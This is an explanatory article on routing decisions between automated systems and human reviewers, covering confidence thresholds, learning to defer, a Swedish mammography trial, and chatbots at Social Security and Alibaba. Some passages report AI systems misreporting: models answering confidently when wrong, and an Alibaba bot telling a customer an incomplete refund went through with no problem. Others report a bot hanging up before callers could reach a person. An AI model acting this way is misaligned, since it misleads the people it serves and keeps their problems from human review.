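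The calculation assumes that flagged claims are no more likely to be wrong than others of their kind. With a good confidence score, they should be more likely to be wrong. If the flagged routine claims included half of the machine's 95 routine errors, silent errors would fall to about 78. The detector could also do worse than the calculation assumes, because the edge cases it misses may be the misleading ones. If the machine got 60 of the 100 missed edge cases wrong instead of 30, there would be about 150 silent errors.

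Changing the threshold changes both the coverage and the error rate. Engineers plot the error rate against coverage, counting only errors in the cases that the machine decides, and a lower curve means a better detector. With no referrals, the office has 100% coverage and an error rate of 2.45%. This detector reduces coverage to 91% and the error rate to 1.3%. Referring 875 claims at random would leave the error rate at 2.45%, while a perfect detector would reduce it to zero by referring only the 245 claims that the machine would get wrong.

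The accuracy of two systems can be compared fairly only at the same coverage, which is the share of cases each system answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is safer.

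### Random checks

Silent errors set off no trigger, so the office has to look for them among the claims it did not flag. It can have people decide a random sample of these claims again, without seeing the machine's answer, and count the errors.

The machine may still be making errors on unflagged claims even if a sample of them contains none. If it got 1% of these claims wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate of about 1% is therefore still just plausible after 300 checks without an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. With 9,125 unflagged claims a month, an error rate of 1% would mean about 91 wrong decisions a month.

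The office's true error rate is 1.3%, so it should expect about four errors in 300 checks. But reviewers who get 5% of claims wrong would also dispute about 15 correct decisions. Unless someone rechecks every dispute, the office would estimate an error rate several times too high.

A sample of 300 would contain only about three of the missed edge cases, too few to show how the machine handles them. The office can combine a year's samples, or check more of the claims that seem most likely to be edge cases, such as those just above the confidence threshold. If it checks more of those claims, it has to give them less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

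### Language models that guess

A language model can act as its own trigger by answering "I don't know", but leading models differ widely in how often they do. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which their firm, Artificial Analysis, now runs on new models. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are those it declined or answered only in part. A model that always admitted ignorance would score 0%.

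In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly. For LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, that share is only 8%.

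A model with a high rate may still be the better choice for some purposes. Judging by its scores, Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Carbon answered 58% correctly and less than 5% wrongly. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Opus 5.5. A system that refers a question only when the model declines to answer would do better with Carbon, because every wrong answer would be a silent error and Carbon gives fewer of them.

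### Training models to abstain

In 2025, leading models rarely declined to answer questions, even when told that wrong answers would be penalized. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models questions in mathematics, medicine and science. They told the models that a right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards only correct answers and does not penalize wrong ones, so guessing can only help.

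One training method gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for referring the case, and deducts λ points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). This is Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 1 ÷ (1 + λ). Answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when λ is 1, and above about 91% when λ is 10.

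On hard mathematics problems, a small model trained with no penalty for wrong answers got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. With a penalty of 10, it got 2.75% wrong, but it declined 34% of the problems and answered about 63% correctly. It lost about three correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. In a system with reviewers, people would have to handle the problems the model declined.

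Better training can sometimes improve both figures. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 1 to train a model that could consult retrieved documents. On one set of factual questions, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training for accuracy alone gave slightly more correct answers (60.3%) but many more wrong ones (39.5%), because the model almost never declined to answer.

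These methods are hard to control. In Mohamadi and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that declined everything, and *KARL* (2026) describes the same "abstention trap" with fixed rewards on factual questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites evidence that fine-tuning, the further training that companies use to adapt a model to their own work, can erode the model's ability to abstain.

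Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They trained models only to answer correctly, then used a separate program to estimate from each model's internal activity whether its answer was right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this approach had error rates 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower on average than three methods of abstention training. The closest competitor, TruthRL, did worse in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The tests covered only factual questions and open models. Even if the two approaches were equally accurate, a separate threshold would suit a system with human reviewers better. If too many cases reach the reviewers, the office can change the threshold the same day, whereas a model trained to abstain would need retraining.

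## How cases are divided between machine and people

Even with a detector's scores, an organisation has to choose how doubtful a case must be before a person reviews it. That choice depends on how much harm errors do, how much reviews cost, how many reviews people have time for, and whether people would do better than the machine.

### Two thresholds

For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest division uses two thresholds. The claims office's machine could estimate the probability that each claim is valid, pay claims above the upper threshold, refuse those below the lower one, and send the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where to put the thresholds when people have time to review only some cases. It assumes calibrated scores and reviewers who never make a mistake.

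Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being valid. Without review, the machine should pay it if *p* is above 50% and refuse it otherwise, so its chance of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A perfect reviewer removes this risk:

errors prevented per review = min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Reviewing a claim at 50% prevents half an error on average, and reviewing one at 95% prevents a twentieth of an error. The office should therefore start with the claims closest to 50% and work outwards until the reviewers run out of time. The two thresholds are then equally far from 50%, for example at 30% and 70%.

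The symmetry depends on the aim of getting as many decisions right as possible. Engineers often aim instead for a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best single cut-off for F1 is at or below 50%, so the band of cases that most need review may be lopsided.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores close to 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. The best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of the cases, whereas the same scores would give about 0.88 with no review. Further review kept raising F1, but by less and less.

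With their score distribution, each additional review quickly becomes less useful. At first, people prevent about one error for every two cases they review. Once they have reviewed the most doubtful 20% of cases, preventing one more error takes about six reviews. After 50% it takes about ten, and after 80% about nineteen. An organisation willing to do up to ten reviews to prevent one error should therefore stop at around half of the cases.

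Most systems should need less review than that, because their scores are more decisive. Muric and Minton applied the method to their company's own system for matching records that refer to the same thing, and predicted an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs. They had no correct answers to check this against, so they assumed that the scores were calibrated. An overconfident system would produce an equally high prediction.

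### What a referral costs

Real reviewers cost money and make mistakes. To take account of both, the office can compare the expected cost of each choice:

if the machine decides: machine's chance of error × cost of an error

if a person decides: cost of a review + person's chance of error × cost of an error

It should refer the claim when the machine's decision would cost more. Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the rule:

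refer if machine's chance of error > (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error) + person's chance of error

Suppose an error costs the office 100, a review costs 4, and reviewers get 5% of claims wrong. Referring a claim then costs 9 on average, 4 for the review and 5 for reviewers' mistakes, so the office should refer a claim when the machine's chance of error is above 9%. This puts the two thresholds at 9% and 91%. The machine refuses claims that are at most 9% likely to be valid, pays those that are at least 91% likely, and refers the rest. This is Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 0.09.

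More than half of the 9% comes from the mistakes. Even if reviews were free, the office should leave a claim to the machine whenever the machine's chance of error was below 5%.

At the same costs, the detector from the previous section saves the office a net 4,600 a month. It flagged 400 edge cases, on which the machine would have been wrong 30% of the time. Leaving one of these to the machine costs 30 on average and reviewing it costs 9, so each review saves 21, or 8,400 in total. The detector also flagged 475 routine claims, on which the machine's error rate is 1%. Reviewing one of these costs 8 more than leaving it to the machine, or 3,800 in total, which cancels almost half of the gain.

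The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose wrongly refusing a valid claim has a weight of 100, because a family goes without money it needs, and wrongly paying an invalid one has a weight of 20. With the same reviewers, the machine should refuse a claim only if it is less than about 5% likely to be valid, but it can pay a claim that is at least about 63% likely to be valid.

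### Five hundred reviews a month

The office may not have enough staff to do every review that is worth its cost. Suppose it can do 500 reviews a month and knows how often the machine and the reviewers are wrong on different kinds of claim. The reviewers' error rate now varies by kind of claim, instead of being 5% for all of them.

| Kind of claim | Claims a month | Machine wrong | Reviewers wrong | Gain per review |
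|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting accounts | 200 | 39% | 37% | −2 |
| Unusual property | 300 | 24% | 5% | 15 |
| Incomplete forms | 300 | 15% | 5% | 6 |
| All others | 9,200 | 0.5% | 5% | −8.5 |

The top two rows are the office's 500 edge cases, the claims on which the machine is most likely to be wrong. Reviewing them would prevent 61 errors. But 200 of these claims have conflicting accounts, and reviewers get those wrong almost as often as the machine does. If the office ranked claims by gain instead, it would review the 300 claims for unusual property and 200 of the incomplete forms. The same number of reviews would then prevent 77 errors.

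That leaves 100 incomplete forms without a review. Reviewing one more would gain 6 after subtracting the cost of the review, so a little extra capacity is worth 6 to the office, which economists call its shadow price. Claims arrive one at a time, and the office can't wait until the end of the month to rank them. It can instead add the 6 to the cost of each review, raising it from 4 to 10. For claims that reviewers get wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for review then rises from 9% to 15%, the machine's error rate on incomplete forms.

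Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best division always gives each case to the person or machine with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a fixed penalty for using their time. In practice the right penalties are unknown, so their method keeps a running tally for each person or machine, raising the penalty when they have received more than their intended share of cases and lowering it when they have received less. This keeps workloads on target over the long run, but it does not add reviewers during a sudden surge.

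### Learning to defer

The office can rank claims by gain only if it knows which ones its reviewers are good at. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains a system to work this out from past decisions. The paper gives the example of a machine that checks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and often misses the kind that lacks pigment. A system that defers based only on its own uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the machine's uncertain answer.

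Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong a system's answers are. Madras and colleagues used the loss of the machine and the person together:

total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × machine's loss + *s* × (person's loss + *γ*)]

Here *s* is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if not, and *γ* is a penalty for each referral. When the system refers a case, the loss depends on the person's answer instead of the machine's. Training adjusts both the machine's answers and the choice of *s*. On a claim with conflicting accounts, the machine's loss is high but the person's is nearly as high, so a referral reduces the loss only slightly, and the penalty can exceed that reduction.

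Older methods used a constant instead of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer is equivalent to these methods if the person does equally well on every case, for instance by always being right. Learning to defer therefore helps only when people's accuracy varies from case to case.

A simple version adjusts the two thresholds on an existing machine to suit the person who receives the cases. It treats two cases with the same score alike, even if reviewers are good at judging one and bad at judging the other. The full version uses the details of the case as well as the score.

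Madras and colleagues tested this version on predicting reoffending from criminal defendants' records. They used a second program to play the human decision-maker, and reversed 30% of its decisions on defendants of below-average age. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the machine. The system learned to refer more cases from the older group, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the machine or the simulated person alone. The method can therefore find a weakness that researchers planted in one clearly defined group, but real reviewers' weaknesses may be harder to find.

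### Data on how people decide

The loss includes the person's answer on every training case, which organisations rarely have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that looks for fraud among thousands of online purchases a day. Analysts might review only the hardest 5%, so nobody knows how they would have decided the rest. Past reviews are a poor guide, because they cover only purchases that were difficult for the machine. The problem is worse with several analysts, because comparing ten people on the same cases requires all ten to review each one, and the team gets through a tenth as many.

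The correct answer may be missing too. A shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. Similarly, the claims office doesn't find out whether it was wrong to refuse a claim unless the claimant appeals and wins.

Leitão and colleagues also object to training the machine and learning how to divide the cases at the same time. The machine can then fail to learn to handle the cases that will be referred to analysts, which leaves it unable to give useful advice on them or decide them when the analysts are away. The researchers suggest training the machine on all cases first and learning the division afterwards. This seems safer for any office whose reviewers are sometimes unavailable.

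The claims office can get some of the missing data from its random checks of unflagged claims. For a new reviewer, a small sample of that person's decisions may be enough. Bary and colleagues describe a method, L2D-Pop, that uses such a sample to infer when to refer cases to a new reviewer.

Wu and colleagues' system learns while it works. It sends each case to one person or machine, sees whether the answer was right, and updates its estimate of only that person or machine, so nobody has to duplicate anyone's work. Each must receive a set share of the cases, so the system keeps learning about all of them. In one test, the researchers trained two programs on medical images from different hospitals and had them divide images from a third. When each took half, the error rate was about 23%. A benchmark trained on all the test answers in advance had an error rate of 16%, so learning on the job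 added about seven percentage points. The method beat random division at every split they tried, including in a test that paired a human volunteer with a program. In all the tests, the system received the right answer immediately, whereas a claims office may wait months for it.

### Several reviewers and changing conditions

When one reviewer is better than the rest at everything, Wu and colleagues' result supports giving that person the cases where their advantage over the alternative is widest, which may not be the hardest ones. If an expert gets 60% of the hardest claims right and a colleague gets 58%, the expert's time is better spent on claims where the expert gets 95% right and the colleague gets 70%.

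Reviewers also tire over the course of a day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. Their system takes into account how many cases it has already sent to a person before sending another. By the cost rule, if tiredness raises the reviewers' error rate in the claims office from 5% to 15%, the threshold for a referral should rise from 9% to 19%.

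The system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but all the fatigue was simulated. The simulated reviewer's performance improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. Hard cases are no more tiring than easy ones, and a lunch break has no effect. The results support taking workload into account, but an office would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire.

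Changing conditions can affect the machine, the reviewers and the division of cases between them. Fraudsters, for example, adapt to whatever the system catches, so a rule that used to pick the better decision-maker may start picking the worse one. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore switch between several rules for dividing cases, depending on how uncertain the system is. In tests on fraud detection, this did better than the leading existing methods. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, applied conformal prediction to the referral decision itself, so that the system can flag cases where the choice of decision-maker is uncertain. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, notes, however, that most methods still ignore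 changes over time in the data and in the experts' behaviour.

An office can also save time by dividing a single case between machine and people. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) split the assessment of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model rated all ten, and people's judgements replaced or supplemented its ratings on only a few. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's average review score almost as well as human judgements on all ten. They were most useful on aspects that mattered for the score and where the model's ratings did not follow people's. A model that always overrates by the same amount does little harm, because a formula can correct for it.

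The saving may be smaller in practice. Tan and colleagues had a language model extract the answers from people's existing reviews of up to 3,408 past conference submissions, instead of asking reviewers about each aspect. But the idea would suit the claims office, where a reviewer might only need to check whether the photographs match the damage described.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening tested such a division. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system called Transpara determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

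Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score throughout, but were to look at the marks only after reading the scan without them. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to call the women in this group back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the scan went through standard double reading.

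A radiologist read every scan and made the final decision, so the machine's coverage was zero. The system used its scores to divide the radiologists' attention among the scans, and the scores were a good basis for this. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the number of cancers that screening found at each risk level.

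| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group over the whole trial (61,248 versus 109,692). Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

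Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed normal. They are the trial's closest measure of silent errors, although some were not yet visible at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result met that criterion but did not show that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

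Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers that screening found in the AI group. The interval-cancer rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between rounds, so many of the extra cancers would have surfaced only after the follow-up period, or never. Early detection can save lives, but treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble does harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early growths that are least likely to become dangerous. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

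The trial also tested two changes at once, a new division of work and help in finding tumours. The division explains the saving in work but probably not the extra cancers found, because a second reader usually finds a few that the first one misses. The scores and marks are a more likely cause, and they can influence a reader for better or worse.

The trial's designers could have gone further and let the machine clear the scans with scores of 1 to 7. In the interim results, this would have avoided about 30,000 of 46,345 readings and missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. At that speed, finding one cancer in this group takes about 100 hours. Leaving aside false alarms, under the cost rule a radiologist should read these scans if catching the cancer at screening is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's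 time.

The same thresholds may not work elsewhere, because the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of its radiologists were experienced. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites in England's public screening programme, without letting it affect patients' care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold.

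## Handing a caller to a person in automated phone and chat service

Companies and public agencies use automated systems to answer phone calls and chats, and pass some of them to staff. The customer is present throughout, unlike a claimant whose form is waiting in a queue. They can correct a misunderstanding on the spot, but can also lose patience and hang up.

### The path of a call

An automated service first has to identify what the caller wants. A keypad menu plays a list of numbered options, so a caller whose problem is not listed has to guess. A speech system matches the caller's own words to a list of known requests, but it may misrecognize the words, and the request still has to be on its list. A voice agent built on a language model can ask follow-up questions and handle unexpected wording, though it may still answer the wrong question.

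In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, put an AI bot on its national phone line. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes a call, reported by a lawyer, in which the caller wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request about an overpayment. The bot replied with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. The lawyer said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP, which represents older Americans, also made about 25 test calls, and on some of them the bot did not distinguish ordinary retirement benefits from Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment with very different rules.

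The automated service then tries to solve the caller's problem. SSA's services can confirm benefits, replace a Medicare card or report the status of a claim, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit of the phone line by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. The bot also had answers to 74 common questions. John McGing, a former SSA employee, called with a less common question about how to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later claw back. He says in KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* that the bot kept giving him canned answers to generic questions. The agency's former chief information officer told KFF that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up its policy data first. Fixed answers keep a bot from inventing rules, but they don't help with edge cases.

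When an automated system can't solve a caller's problem, a person has to take over. A keypad menu leaves this to the caller, who presses a key for an operator if there is one. Speech systems often transfer callers after failing to understand them several times. SSA's bot lets callers ask for an "agent", but McGing pressed keys to no effect and reached a person only after the bot malfunctioned. Other callers told their lawyers that the bot treated their question as answered and hung up before they could ask for a person.

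Some newer systems monitor the conversation for triggers like those described earlier. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese company Alibaba used in 2024 for chats on its shopping site Taobao. One program looked for signs of frustration, and another for requests the AI could not handle. Each chat also had a human supervisor, who could step in at any time.

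The last step, the handover, requires a free member of staff. When SSA expects a wait of more than five minutes, it offers to call back. Its system tries three times and cancels any callbacks left at the end of the day. Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, told AARP that she asked for a callback that never came. Her benefit payments had stopped because she had closed her old bank account, and she needed help from a US senator's office to resolve the problem.

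The person who answers also needs to know what has happened so far. A keypad system may pass on only the menu choice, so the caller has to explain everything again. A language model can write a summary, but the summary may repeat the model's mistake. On Taobao, the supervisor takes over the same chat. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through with no problem. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the fee. A summary that read "refund processed, no problem" might have led the worker to close the chat.

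### Containment rate

The containment rate is the share of calls or chats that end without reaching a person. Managers like it because each contained call saves staff time. But a call also counts as contained if the caller gives up, so a company can raise the rate by making its staff harder to reach.

Suppose the invented claims office has 1,000 callers a week. At first, callers can ask for a person at any time. The office then adds several questions they must answer before it will transfer them. In both versions, staff solve 90% of the problems that reach them, and half of the callers with unsolved problems call again.

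| | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Machine solves the problem | 300 | 350 |
| Caller gives up | 0 | 250 |
| Caller reaches a person | 700 | 400 |
| Containment rate | 30% | 60% |
| Problems solved | 930 | 710 |
| Repeat calls | 35 | 145 |

The containment rate doubles while the number of solved problems falls by almost a quarter. People who call again and give up again raise the rate further.

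Repeat calls are a better measure because they reveal unsolved problems, but they miss people who give up for good, visit an office or get help from a senator. Confirmed resolution is better still. The office can measure it by asking callers whether their problem is solved, or by checking for itself, for example by looking up whether a replacement card went out. Surveys also have gaps, since only 17% of Taobao chats received a rating. A contained call with an unsolved problem is a kind of silent error, so the office could look for such calls by following up a random sample, as it does for wrong decisions on unflagged claims.

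### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran an experiment on its system in August 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. It randomly assigned the workers to two groups by employee number. For the first two weeks, both groups handled all their chats themselves. For the next 17 days, 302 workers supervised the AI on some chats, while the other 345 carried on as before.

The AI took only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. Its supervisors also handled other chats themselves, and workers typically had about three chats open at once. The experiment therefore compares a person with an AI supervised by a busy person.

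Standard chats were about 15% shorter in the AI group. (The paper reports 16.8%, but that figure treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days was 2.3 percentage points higher, which could be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI had little effect on whether problems got solved. That conclusion is uncertain because the margin of error includes an increase in repeat contacts of about five points, and the increase was statistically significant when they analysed the results by hour instead of by day.

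In the AI group, the chats left to people were rated 0.091 points higher and were about 2% shorter. Workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. The gain is small but applies to 94% of all chats, so it roughly offsets the large loss on the rest. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

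To see what happened after different kinds of escalation, the researchers then took 11,069 of the AI's chats and matched each with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. The table gives the differences between the paired chats, with the paper's logarithms converted to percentages.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
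|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Supervisor chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the AI couldn't handle a request, the handover took extra time, but customers ended up as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. Handovers triggered by frustration usually came late in the chat, after much anger had built up, and they went badly. Supervisors acting on their own initiative stepped in much earlier.

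Workers also seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model graded their messages as having fewer useful questions and weaker solutions, but about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers gave up on customers they thought they had already lost. Alibaba also gave workers little financial reason to try harder, because it paid for these chats by number and gave quality bonuses only for other chats.

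The comparisons in the table are not based on random assignment. The researchers matched chats on the type of problem, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, but they could not match on how the customer's mood would develop. A customer who became furious with the AI might also have become annoyed with a person, but was matched with a customer who had only started out equally calm. The figures for frustrated customers therefore probably exaggerate the harm. Supervisors may also have picked chats that they could still rescue, which would make stepping in early look better than it is. Alibaba could test the effect of timing by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover.

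A manager would count the 35% of chats that never reached a person as successes. Customers came back no more often afterward, yet these chats account for roughly two-thirds of the fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the AI communicated, since the problems seem to have been solved about as often. The AI dates from 2024, and a current model might solve more problems and write more pleasantly. Faster replies alone would not fix late handovers.

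Alibaba could also employ specialists who only supervise the AI. They might spot problems sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already failed to help. They would also lose familiarity with ordinary chats, much as Bainbridge's operators did with the plant. The other workers' customers might lose the small benefit the experiment found.

### The Social Security phone line

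In the year to September 2025, SSA's national line received about 94 million calls. Automation handled 35 million and employees handled 33 million, according to the inspector general's audit. About 25 million ended without service because the caller hung up or missed the callback, SSA cancelled the callback, or all the lines were busy. The figures count calls, so a person who tried five times could be counted five times. About 35% of calls reached an employee, so the containment rate, strictly defined as the share of calls that did not reach one, was about 65%, compared with the 37% that automation handled.

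Even the 37% is probably too high. Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address counted twice. A table SSA sent to Congress shows 24.7 million self-service calls in the seven months to April 2025, or 3.5 million a month. That leaves about 10 million of the year's total for the next five months, or 2 million a month. Total calls fell by only about a sixth, so much of the drop in self-service calls probably comes from the new counting method. The audit found the published figures accurate, but its finding that SSA served 65% more callers than the year before relies partly on the old count.

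SSA's main measure of waiting is the "average speed of answer", which was 15 minutes for the year. It counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Employees handled 23.8 million calls by callback, and those callers waited 108.6 minutes on average. Another 9.3 million callers stayed on the line and waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Across both groups, the average wait was about an hour and a half.

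| Average minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Wait on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

The agency and its critics both cite the audit in their favour. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration (SSA) stresses that its figures were accurate and its service improved. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for the audit, told Nextgov that true waits were more than three times as long as the agency's chief had claimed. The table supports the agency on the improvement, because all three measures fell sharply after January. But SSA's release mislabels the speed of answer as the "average wait time", and on that point the table supports Warren.

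Automation was only one cause of the improvement. In July 2025 SSA moved about 1,000 employees a day from local offices to the national line, and the time to answer a call fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* argues that this hurt other work, and that staff added to the phones later had only a few hours of training. SSA told the auditors that its employees do not transfer callers to one another, so a caller who reaches someone without the right knowledge may have to start again. The agency's table casts some doubt on the claim about other work. Between 2024 and 2026, waits at local offices fell from 30 to 21 minutes, and the backlog at processing centres shrank by 7%, but local office employees answered 20% fewer phone calls.

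The reported figures improved again in 2026. The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes in the year to September, and automation handled 40% of calls, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). There had been no busy signals for six months. The Cibola Citizen, a local newspaper, printed an agency figure of 0.6 minutes for July.

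An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that employees answer almost at once, or that nearly everyone who faces a wait accepts a callback. SSA no longer regularly publishes the hold and callback times that would show which is true. According to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security's Bisignano Reports 'Record Low' Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*, SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano confirmed at a June 2026 hearing that callbacks still count as zero minutes and said they generally take less than 30 minutes. That would be a large improvement on the 62 minutes of September 2025.

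The share of calls that are automated also depends on which calls are counted. In June 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) put it at nearly 40%. Its table for October 2025 to April 2026 shows 48.3 million calls, of which self-service handled 13.2 million and employees handled 22.9 million. Self-service handled 27% of all calls, or 37% of those that got any service. About 12 million calls, a quarter of the total, got none. The agency's *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* states that 90% of calls were "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks", but this is a poor measure of automation because employees make the callbacks.

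Nobody knows how many of the automated calls solved the caller's problem. In SSA's survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but the survey covers only callers who have spoken to an employee. The agency collects opinions on its automated service through its website, where they are mixed with comments on other topics. Offering the same short survey at the end of automated calls would provide much of the missing information.

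### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying that it had not considered all the relevant factors and that the jobs were not redundant. A bot that removes 2,000 calls a week may still leave staff with as much work as before if other calls increase or the remaining ones take longer.

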